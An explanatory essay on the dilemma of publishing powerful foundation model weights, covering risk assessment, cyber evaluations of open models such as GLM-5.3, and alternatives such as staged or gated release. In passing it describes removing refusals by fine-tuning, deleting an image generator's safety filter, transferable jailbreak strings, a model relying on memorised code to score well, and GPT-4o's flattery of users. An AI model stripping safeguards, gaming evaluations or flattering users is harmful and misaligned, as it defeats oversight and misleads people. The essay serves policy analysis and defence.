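# The dilemma of open-sourcing highly capable foundation models

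## The decision and what the 2023 report says about it

A foundation model is an AI model that people can adapt to many tasks because it has learned from a broad body of data. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The developer of such a model must decide whether to keep it on its own computers and let customers send it requests, or publish it for anyone to download. Publication ends the developer's control over the model. This lets outsiders check the model, build on it and depend less on a handful of companies, but it is dangerous if the model can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

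Models that anyone can download are no longer far behind those that companies keep private. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), ranks two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, as the most powerful downloadable models yet. Both come close to the best American models.

### What a developer hands over

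A developer that open-sources a model releases a file of its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023, has about 70 billion weights and takes up 129 gigabytes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the report that set out the dilemma discussed here, estimated that the computing to train that model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Anyone with the file could run the model on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

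A person who has the weights can use the model without the developer knowing. They can study its inner workings, which researchers value. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on data they choose, to teach it a neglected language or remove its refusals. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove. Seger and colleagues note that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Anyone who makes such changes can share them, so many people who lack the skill to make them can still use them.

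The largest models are harder to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, forty times as many as the Llama model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of such models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

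A developer that changes its mind about a release can delete its own copy of the model, but not the copies other people have downloaded. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2. The company took it down within hours because, as 404 Media reported, the researchers had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

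*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Seger co-wrote, compares two cases from OpenAI. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights, and people download the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues grant that a takedown makes a model much harder for most people to reach. But it does little against someone determined to find it, and altered copies are not hard to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the site carried more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised that their safeguards had been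 removed.

The permanence benefits honest users because nobody can take the model away, raise its price or suddenly change its behaviour. In 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, cites this as a warning to everyone who depends on a closed model.

### Degrees of openness

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these options into six levels, based on releases from 2018 to 2022.

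| Level | What outsiders can do | Example at first release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Use weaker or more restricted versions first, with more to follow | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted access | Send requests through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| API access | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's machines | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
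| Downloadable | Take the weights and run them wherever they like | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Take the weights, the training data, the code and the documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The levels don't form a neat scale. Staged release is a schedule that can end at any of the levels below it; for example, people can now download GPT-2. A developer can also restrict hosted access, API access or downloads to people it has vetted. Solaiman considered this vetting unreliable for downloads, since a recipient can forward the file. Meta soon had this problem with its first LLaMA model. It gave the weights only to researchers it had approved individually, but the weights leaked to the public internet within about a week.

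The distinction that matters for this decision is between API access and downloading. With API access, the developer runs the model and can restrict it, monitor how people use it, or switch it off. This is usually called structured access. The developer can do none of these things with a model that others have downloaded. Seger and colleagues call a model "open-source" if anyone may download it without vetting and the release includes at least the weights and the architecture, which is the code that lays out the model's structure. This report calls the same thing open release.

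Software developers use "open source" more strictly, and most downloadable models don't meet their definition. Llama 2 is the usual example. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this clause seemed to shut out a few social media rivals, including Snapchat. The agreement also prohibits using Llama 2 or its output to improve a competing language model. It bans a long list of other uses, including military work, operating critical infrastructure and anything to do with controlled substances.

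The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, objected at once. Its definition rules out discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour, and in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* it found both in Meta's terms. It argued against restricting fields of use because no one can know in advance which uses will turn out well, and a ban on uses involving critical infrastructure or controlled substances excludes valuable work as well as harmful work.

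Llama 2 also lacks some parts of a fully open model. Meta published the weights and code but not the training data, so outsiders can run the model but cannot retrace how it was made. Landay calls this "open distribution".

Seger and colleagues set aside the dispute over licensing, and they are right to for their purpose. Meta's terms forbid users to write malware or develop weapons, and require anyone who breaks the agreement to delete the model. That requirement works against a company that Meta can identify and sue, but hardly at all against the people Seger and colleagues are worried about.

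### The report's argument

Seger and colleagues submitted their report on 29 September 2023, two months after Llama 2 came out and while Meta was arguing loudly for openness. Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, led the work. Her 21 co-authors came from universities including Cambridge, Oxford and Harvard, from policy and legal institutes, and from the Canadian AI institute Mila. Because there were so many authors, they added a note that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim.

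The 2023 report bases its argument on what "highly capable" foundation models may soon be able to do. These models perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. The report avoids the more common word "frontier" because a model can fall behind the state of the art and remain just as dangerous. Its concern is extreme risk, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example through new biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. As evidence that this risk was near, it cites Anthropic, which had biosecurity experts test its Claude model in 2023. Anthropic judged the help that such models gave to a would-be attacker "likely small today" but thought it could become real in two to three years.

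That forecast has held up fairly well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off their early warnings, or that they could not rule out the models having crossed a danger threshold. They added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The second step in the argument is that releasing a model's weights makes such safeguards optional for users. A developer that offers structured access instead can filter requests, close accounts and inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning. The authors add that one release can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of two downloadable models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.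 Openness also helps defenders, but the authors tentatively conclude that it will help attackers more when models are highly capable.

Seger and colleagues group the benefits of open release into three kinds: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They think a developer can secure part of each in other ways, such as special access for researchers, but admit that these substitutes do not make up for everything. Local use, a benefit listed by Tse and colleagues, looks especially hard to replace. A hospital that may not let patient data leave the building, or a user without a reliable internet connection, needs a local copy of the model.

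The authors conclude from these steps that some highly capable models, likely to arrive soon, should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially".

The contestable part of this thesis is the claim that models whose risks exceed their benefits are close, since hardly anyone wants to release such a model. The authors are not quite consistent about this. In the abstract they call such models likely in the near future, in the body they say it is prudent to assume that the next generation could pose extreme risks, and in a footnote they decline to predict how risky that generation will be. The three statements fit together best as advice that, because nobody knows when a model's risks will exceed its benefits, developers should have a way to check before each release and be willing to act on a bad result.

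### The comparison with open-source software

Much of the enthusiasm for open release comes from software, where publishing the code has worked very well for decades. Outsiders find faults that the original programmers missed, and somebody writes a patch, which usually fixes the fault and reaches most users through an automatic update. Seger and colleagues accept this history but argue that it doesn't carry over to highly capable models, because each of these stages works less well for them.

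Fixes are harder to make. Researchers don't understand the inner workings of these models well enough to trace a bad behaviour to its source. Some faults, such as bias, come from the training data and may be impossible to remove completely. Others come from how language models work. For example, a model cannot reliably distinguish an instruction that an attacker has planted in a document from the ordinary text around it.

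The developer of an open model also cannot push a fix to users. Each user has to download the new version, and each business that built a product on the old one has to rebuild that product. With a closed model, the company updates its own servers and every customer gets the new version with the next request. The authors concede that other software has this problem too, since users very often fail to install patches and may not know they need them.

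Finally, users may not want the fix. A software patch protects the person who installs it and often improves the program, but a safety update to a model often removes a capability. The report gives the example of an artist who uses an image generator for nudes and so has good reason to keep the version that still produces them. An attacker has even more reason to avoid the update.

The three points are not equally strong. The first applies to closed models too, although their developers can at least add a filter for a fault they cannot fix. The second is a difference of degree. The third seems the most durable, because better research tools and faster updates would not change what users want.

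### Five recommendations and their limits

The report ends with advice to developers, standards bodies and governments:

1. Governments and developers should accept that open release will be too dangerous for certain very powerful models, at least at first.
2. Developers should base the decision on a rigorous risk assessment, which has to cover what others could make of the model by fine-tuning it as well as the model as it stands.
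3. Developers should consider other ways to reach the goals of open release at less risk, such as staged release, structured access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together, component by component, when it is safe to publish which parts of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open release and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through liability law, regulation, licensing or fines.

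The authors include the fifth recommendation because they doubt that developers will follow the other four on their own. For instance, a company might choose friendly assessors or fail to act on their findings. The authors also warn that a firm could use safety as a pretext to hinder its competitors.

The 2023 report does not claim that any model of that year was already too risky to publish, and it describes open release as "a valuable practice in most cases". It calls its recommendations incomplete and preliminary. It does not cover specialised models, such as drug-design tools that a chemist could use to design poisons, but it urges similar care with them.

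The authors also do not want a dangerous model withheld permanently. Defences improve, and a model that would do serious damage this year may be harmless once hospitals, software companies and governments have prepared for what it can do. This is also why they give so much weight to irreversibility, since a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. Waiting deprives everyone who could have used the model in the meantime, and the authors offer no measure of society's preparedness that a developer could use to decide when to stop waiting.

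## Estimating the harm that a release would add

Much of the risk that Seger and colleagues want developers to assess depends on whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. To judge this offence–defence balance, they use five factors from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), in which Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing research reduces misuse. The table applies the factors to a description of a flaw that a software company can patch and to a finding that would help someone build a biological weapon.

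| Factor | Patchable software flaw | Knowledge useful for a biological weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual possession: would each side get the knowledge anyway? | Attackers often would, since they hunt for the same flaws | Few attackers would, while government laboratories may already have it |
| Capacity to absorb and apply: who can use it? | Many people on both sides | Few people, because the work takes laboratory skill |
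| Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on a defence? | The company and many outside programmers, within days | A small number of specialists, over years |
| Availability of solutions: does a good fix exist? | Usually, in the form of a patch | Perhaps not; some diseases have no vaccine or cure |
| Cost of spreading solutions: how hard is it to get the fix to everyone? | Low, where updates install themselves | High, since someone must make and deliver millions of doses |

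Publishing a software flaw mostly helps defenders, because many people start work on an easy fix and attackers learn something they might have found themselves. Attackers benefit more than defenders when a dangerous biological finding is published, because a defence may take years or never come. The main protection is that few people have the laboratory skill to use such a finding, and a highly capable model could remove that protection by guiding a novice through the work.

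Even with software, the advantage to defenders depends on the fix reaching people. Nobody can easily patch a twenty-year-old controller in a water plant.

A foundation model is harder to judge than either example because releasing it may help a programmer find software flaws and also help someone else make a pathogen. Each field needs its own assessment, since a net benefit in one doesn't cancel a net harm in another.

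The answers also change over time, especially on whether people could get the same abilities without the release. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000. Withholding a model mostly delays the spread of its abilities, so the benefit depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

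### Added to what?

With the five factors a developer knows where to look but still has no measure of the harm. The main scholarly criticism of warnings about open models concerns this gap. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected that such warnings often describe what a model could do without asking what people could do already. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little if a search engine turns up the same instructions. They want assessors to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can do with the web, closed models and older software. Their test has six steps:

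1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences cope with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, a criminal writes an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A language model writes such emails fluently, but criminals wrote them before, and spam filters and browser warnings work the same way whoever wrote the message. Someone who considers only the model's ability would find a serious threat, but may find that a release adds little to it after accounting for existing phishing and defenses.

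Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps. Their example for cyberattacks was the 2023 report by Seger and colleagues. The studies covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why their readers disagreed so much. Kapoor and colleagues found the research at the time insufficient to determine how much risk open models added.

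That finding means there is too little evidence to measure the risk, not that the risk is small. The six steps can't settle who should carry the burden of proof. People who fear an irreversible mistake more than needless restrictions will want evidence that a model is safe before anyone publishes it, while others will want proof of added harm before anyone withholds it.

Critics of the marginal-risk test also argue that the baseline rises with every release. Once a model is public, the next developer includes it in the baseline when estimating the harm its own model would add. If each release raises attackers' success rate by a tenth over the models already available, each developer may accept the increase because it looks small, but after ten releases the rate will be 2.6 times what it was at the start.

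This seems right to me as a reply to anyone who would judge a series of releases one at a time, but it doesn't make the current baseline useless.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to compare it with the models already available, because withholding it does little good if people can already download an equally dangerous one. A government that wants to know how successive releases are changing the risk also needs a baseline fixed at some earlier date.

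### Testing what others could make of the model

The model a developer tests is often safer than the versions other people will make from it. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and Seger and colleagues point out that it can even make the model more dangerous than it was before safety training. This takes suitable data, computing power and roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course. A model that refuses every dangerous question in testing may still contain the knowledge needed to answer, so a developer that counts refusals learns little about the risk of releasing it.

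Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure the worst case by doing what a skilled, well-funded attacker might do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues describe training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks, then comparing it with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous abilities.

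The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

The study combines the two demands well by testing a modified model, as Seger and colleagues asked, and comparing it with what already exists, as Kapoor and colleagues asked. However, its estimate of the worst case is limited by what the testers could achieve, and someone with better methods a year later may get more out of the same weights. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. Finally, because the study compares the model with other open models, the baseline rises as those models improve.

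### How far open models trail closed ones

If attackers will soon get the same ability from another model, a release adds less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for cyberattacks in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest require ten or more years of experience. AISI also had each model make ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

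GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the simulated attack, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

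The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar cyber abilities. Kimi K3, whose weights were released too late for AISI's comparison, later outperformed GLM-5.2 in tests that CAISI published.

The open models were cheaper too. At advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. It cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that didn't get as far. Low prices matter because an attacker can pay for many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

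AISI cautions that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into. It treats the long attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. However, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. It tested only cyber abilities, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

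If a company with the best closed model published the weights today, attackers would get the model's abilities roughly 4 to 7 months sooner, by current estimates. Publishing a model that only equals the best open one would give them almost no head start. The gap between closed and open models depends on some developers continuing to publish, and it could widen if they stopped.

AISI also declined to predict whether open models would catch up with the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen.

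### GLM-5.3

Z.AI came close to Mythos Preview on some tests within about five months. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month, after a two-week delay for safety work. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

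CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, so it has an interest in concluding that open models are dangerous.

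Anthropic's researchers first tested models on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They counted how often each model built a complete exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of this size.

Blanco reports that in 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the older GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. On this test, the release of GLM-5.3 added an ability that was missing from GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had published only about ten weeks earlier.

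Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's developer. GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were also weak.

The security firm Irregular tested the model separately in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 simulated attacks in which each stage depended on earlier ones. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

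Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. When its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model relied partly on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice the change, but that doesn't help it with unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models. Memory of known flaws also can't explain the browser attack, because nobody had reported those flaws before.

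GLM-5.3 is now part of the baseline, so the next developer with a model of equal cyber ability can truthfully say that publishing it would add little harm.

### The record since release

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objected on 6 October that the warnings did not match what had happened. He accepts that GLM-5.3 crossed the capability threshold that people associated with Mythos, but more than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. Blanco likewise found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert suspects that even an accidental release of Mythos itself would have left the world more or less fine, with more incidents but no abrupt change. He also admits that he has much to learn about how cybersecurity works in practice and that the answer will take years to become clear.

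Less than six weeks have passed without a serious attack being publicly traced to GLM-5.3, and how much that shows depends on how often one expected such attacks. Suppose they would occur at random, at an average of one a week. The chance of seeing none by 6 October would then be below 1%, so their absence is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the average were one every two months, the chance of seeing none would be about 53%. If serious attacks using the model occurred at that same rate but investigators could trace only one in five to it, the chance would be about 88%. Lambert therefore has a good case against predictions of immediate and visible disaster, but a much weaker one against predictions of a slow rise in break-ins.

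Investigators will often be unable to identify the model used in an attack, since no developer can monitor a copy on an attacker's own machine. Lambert also notes that public reports attribute most known attacks involving AI to closed models. This may be because attackers prefer closed models, or because their use of open ones is harder to detect.

Defenders may also have prepared well. Before GLM-5.3 existed, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If their repairs prevented attacks in September, the lack of attacks supports giving defenders a head start, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without one.

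A few weeks without a noticeable rise in cyberattacks after a model's release provide little evidence about whether it makes biological attacks more likely. Ordinary computer break-ins are frequent enough that a rise should eventually show up in the statistics. A biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people would be so rare that years could pass without one even if the release had doubled the risk.

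## Choosing between open release and its alternatives

Even a good estimate of the added harm isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to publish, because the developer can often provide part of the benefit in other ways. Seger and colleagues examine how much each benefit of open release depends on publication.

### Outside evaluation and faster progress

Publishing a model lets anyone search it for faults. Seger and colleagues think this helps little with simple bugs, such as a web page that exposes customers' data, because users can report them and the developer can fix them. They think it helps more with dangerous behaviour that nobody predicted, some of which appears only after someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to other software.

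The substitutes for open release that Seger and colleagues propose include auditors with special access, teams who attack the model before release, and rewards for members of the public who report safety problems. OpenAI offered a total of $20,000 in such rewards for ChatGPT. The more than 1,500 submissions seem to have revealed few problems that OpenAI's own testers had missed. The main drawback of these substitutes is a loss of independence, since the developer picks the auditors. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to consider mandatory audits.

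Open release also speeds up progress, especially on new applications. Any business can adapt the model to its own product and test the result thoroughly. A developer could offer plug-ins or vetted downloads instead, but then someone has to approve each new idea or customer.

How much open release helps safety research depends on the kind of research. Researchers can use the developer's interface to measure how a model answers questions, but they need almost full access to study its inner workings. In 2023 the techniques for studying inner workings couldn't yet handle the largest models, so Seger and colleagues saw little immediate gain from releasing those models openly. That reason for expecting little gain weakens as the techniques improve.

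They expected open release to do less to improve the abilities of the best models. Training a new foundation model already cost $10 million to $100 million in computing, and they cited projections that this would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. They therefore expected advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from leading laboratories. They also doubted that faster progress of this sort was a benefit.

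### Wider control, in four senses

People who favour open release often say that it "democratizes" AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word and find that open release helps with some much more than others.

| What people want to spread | What open release adds | Other ways to pursue it | What those ways lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development: who helps to build AI | The most, since outsiders can study and change the model | Training courses and subsidised computing | Newcomers still can't change a closed model without permission |
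| Use: who benefits from AI | A good deal, since people can adapt the model to their needs | Hosted access, or a trusted operator who shares the results, such as new medicines | Users can't adapt the model freely or keep a copy |
| Profits: who gets the money | Some, since users pay the developer less and rivals can compete | Taxes, or a pledge by developers to give away enormous profits | The money arrives only if governments or companies pass it on |
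| Governance: who makes the decisions | The least | Citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards, regulation | A company can ignore advice that no law enforces |

A company can even benefit from releasing its model openly. Outsiders improve the model for free, and the company can use their improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

Much of this scepticism rests on the expectation that outsiders would stay far from the frontier because they lacked chips, data and skilled staff. The open models of 2026 have come much closer. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that model, released in June, had similar overall abilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a broad index of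 AI ability, compared with 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Taken literally, the expectation still holds, because GLM-5.3 followed the frontier and did not advance it. Z.ai is also a listed company rather than a group of volunteers. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that its shares had risen more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security executive Pukar Hamal says that American companies still have the most chips and data.

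The inference that open models would put little competitive pressure on the leading companies has held up badly. Developers who find Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 too expensive can get similar coding ability from GLM-5.2 for as little as a quarter of the cost, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), also from DeepLearning.AI. Open release seems to spread profits and control more widely than Seger and colleagues expected, though the models themselves still come from well-funded companies.

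### A rule for the comparison

Seger and colleagues give their advice in words. The following rule is a reconstruction of it, not a formula of theirs:

*Open release is right only if its extra benefit over the best alternative exceeds its extra expected harm.*

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose open release has a benefit of 30 and a 1% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10, so the net benefit is 20. Gated download, in which only vetted recipients get the weights, has a benefit of 24 and a 0.2% chance of the same harm, so its net benefit is 22. The developer should choose gated download even though open release does more good than harm, because switching to open release would add 6 of benefit but 8 of expected harm.

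If the chance of harm from open release were 0.5%, publishing would score higher, 25 to 22. The two options tie at 0.8%. None of the tests in the previous section can distinguish a 0.5% chance of disaster from a 1% chance, so a developer can't use the rule to decide from measurements alone. The rule does exclude some bad arguments, such as the argument for publishing a model merely because it does more good than harm. It also exposes arguments that consider only one effect of a similar model already being available to download, since another release would then add less harm but also less benefit.

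Under the rule so far, every option is final, but a developer that starts with a gated download can still publish later. Suppose it thinks the chance of harm from open release is equally likely to be 0.4% or 1.2%. The average is 0.8%, so publishing now and gating permanently are both worth 22. If a trial period would reveal the true figure, the developer could publish if it is 0.4%, for a value of 26, and keep the gate if it is 1.2%, for a value of 22. That averages 24, so the trial is worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by less than 2. If the developer learns nothing from the trial and nobody uses the time to improve defences, the delay is a loss.

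### Staged release

Staged release is the most direct way to get this information. Seger and colleagues describe a developer that offers larger and larger versions through an interface, watches how people use each one, and adds safeguards before releasing the next. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, they take this as a warning that open release will probably lead to misuse, because anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards. A lack of trouble is weaker evidence that open release would be safe, since people using an interface can't modify the model as freely as they could with the weights.

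OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published weights at each stage, which was riskier than a staged release that doesn't. It announced the model in February but released only the smallest version, citing the danger of mass-produced fake text. The full version, with 1.5 billion weights, followed in November. In the meantime, OpenAI gave research institutions access to study the model's biases and ways of detecting its output. But researchers at Brown University published a replica of the full model in August, so people could already download a close equivalent during the last months that OpenAI withheld it.

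A developer that stages its release also loses customers if competitors don't wait, and everyone else gets the benefits later. Seger and colleagues suggest that regulation could apply the same procedure to the whole industry, which would address the loss of customers but not the delay.

### Gated download

A gated download gives researchers and businesses nearly everything that publication would, including the freedom to study and change the weights. Seger and colleagues recommend that developers check each recipient's identity, funding and plans, and put a distinctive fingerprint in each copy where possible. A fingerprint helps a developer find out who leaked a model, but the developer still can't undo the leak.

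Restrictions on access to a model's weights can fail quickly. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within about a week of its release, when someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan in early March 2023. Meta then faced the risks of open release without having chosen it.

In the invented example, a 20% chance of a leak would produce the 0.2% chance of disaster under gating, if a leaked model is as dangerous as a published one. Gating loses its advantage over open release when the chance of a leak passes 40%, even if the public gains nothing from the leaked copy. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, the overall chance reaches 40% with about 25 recipients. Gating may therefore be better than open release when a few auditors have access, but not when a whole research community does.

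When a developer has more applicants for model access than it can accept, Seger and colleagues expect it to favour people it knows and collaborators who support its market interests. They propose that an independent body decide who gets access, and suggest Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute.

### Research interfaces for vetted outsiders

A developer can let vetted outsiders work on a model through a special interface instead of sending them the weights, which they could leak. The interface could permit much more fine-tuning and inspection than ordinary customers get.

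The weakness is that the developer decides what researchers can find out. Seger and colleagues cite a study that left out a comparison between two OpenAI models because the researchers couldn't establish whether both had started from the same base model. Researchers may not know which permissions to request, and a company has little reason to tell them everything it suspects about its own product.

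Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, instead giving vetted cybersecurity defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company later split the next generation into two products, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describe Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations.

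This arrangement helps the defenders on the list, but Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams also need such tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Z.ai has a product to promote, but a case from the summer supports its point. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems, safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help, and the company used the downloadable GLM-5.2 instead.

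### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to train a model that never learns the dangerous material, and then publish it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon, and measured this knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology.

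Their filter first searched every training document for terms from a list. The strict version discarded any document with at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the suspect documents in the final phase and let many through. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

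The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder form of the biology test, where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within several hundred steps.

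This attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The attack used an existing research dataset, which, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A filtered model can also use dangerous knowledge that someone supplies. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes such material helped, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. This weakness matters less for facts that are hard to find, since an attacker must find them first. A bigger uncertainty is whether the findings apply to much larger models such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as the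 models tested.

Filtering takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers too. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and some at Anthropic, propose a way to avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part learns only some of the time. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

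One experiment used a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching modules on and off gave results close to those of five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute. The method performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models.

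Modules also worked better than filtering when some labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, a model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

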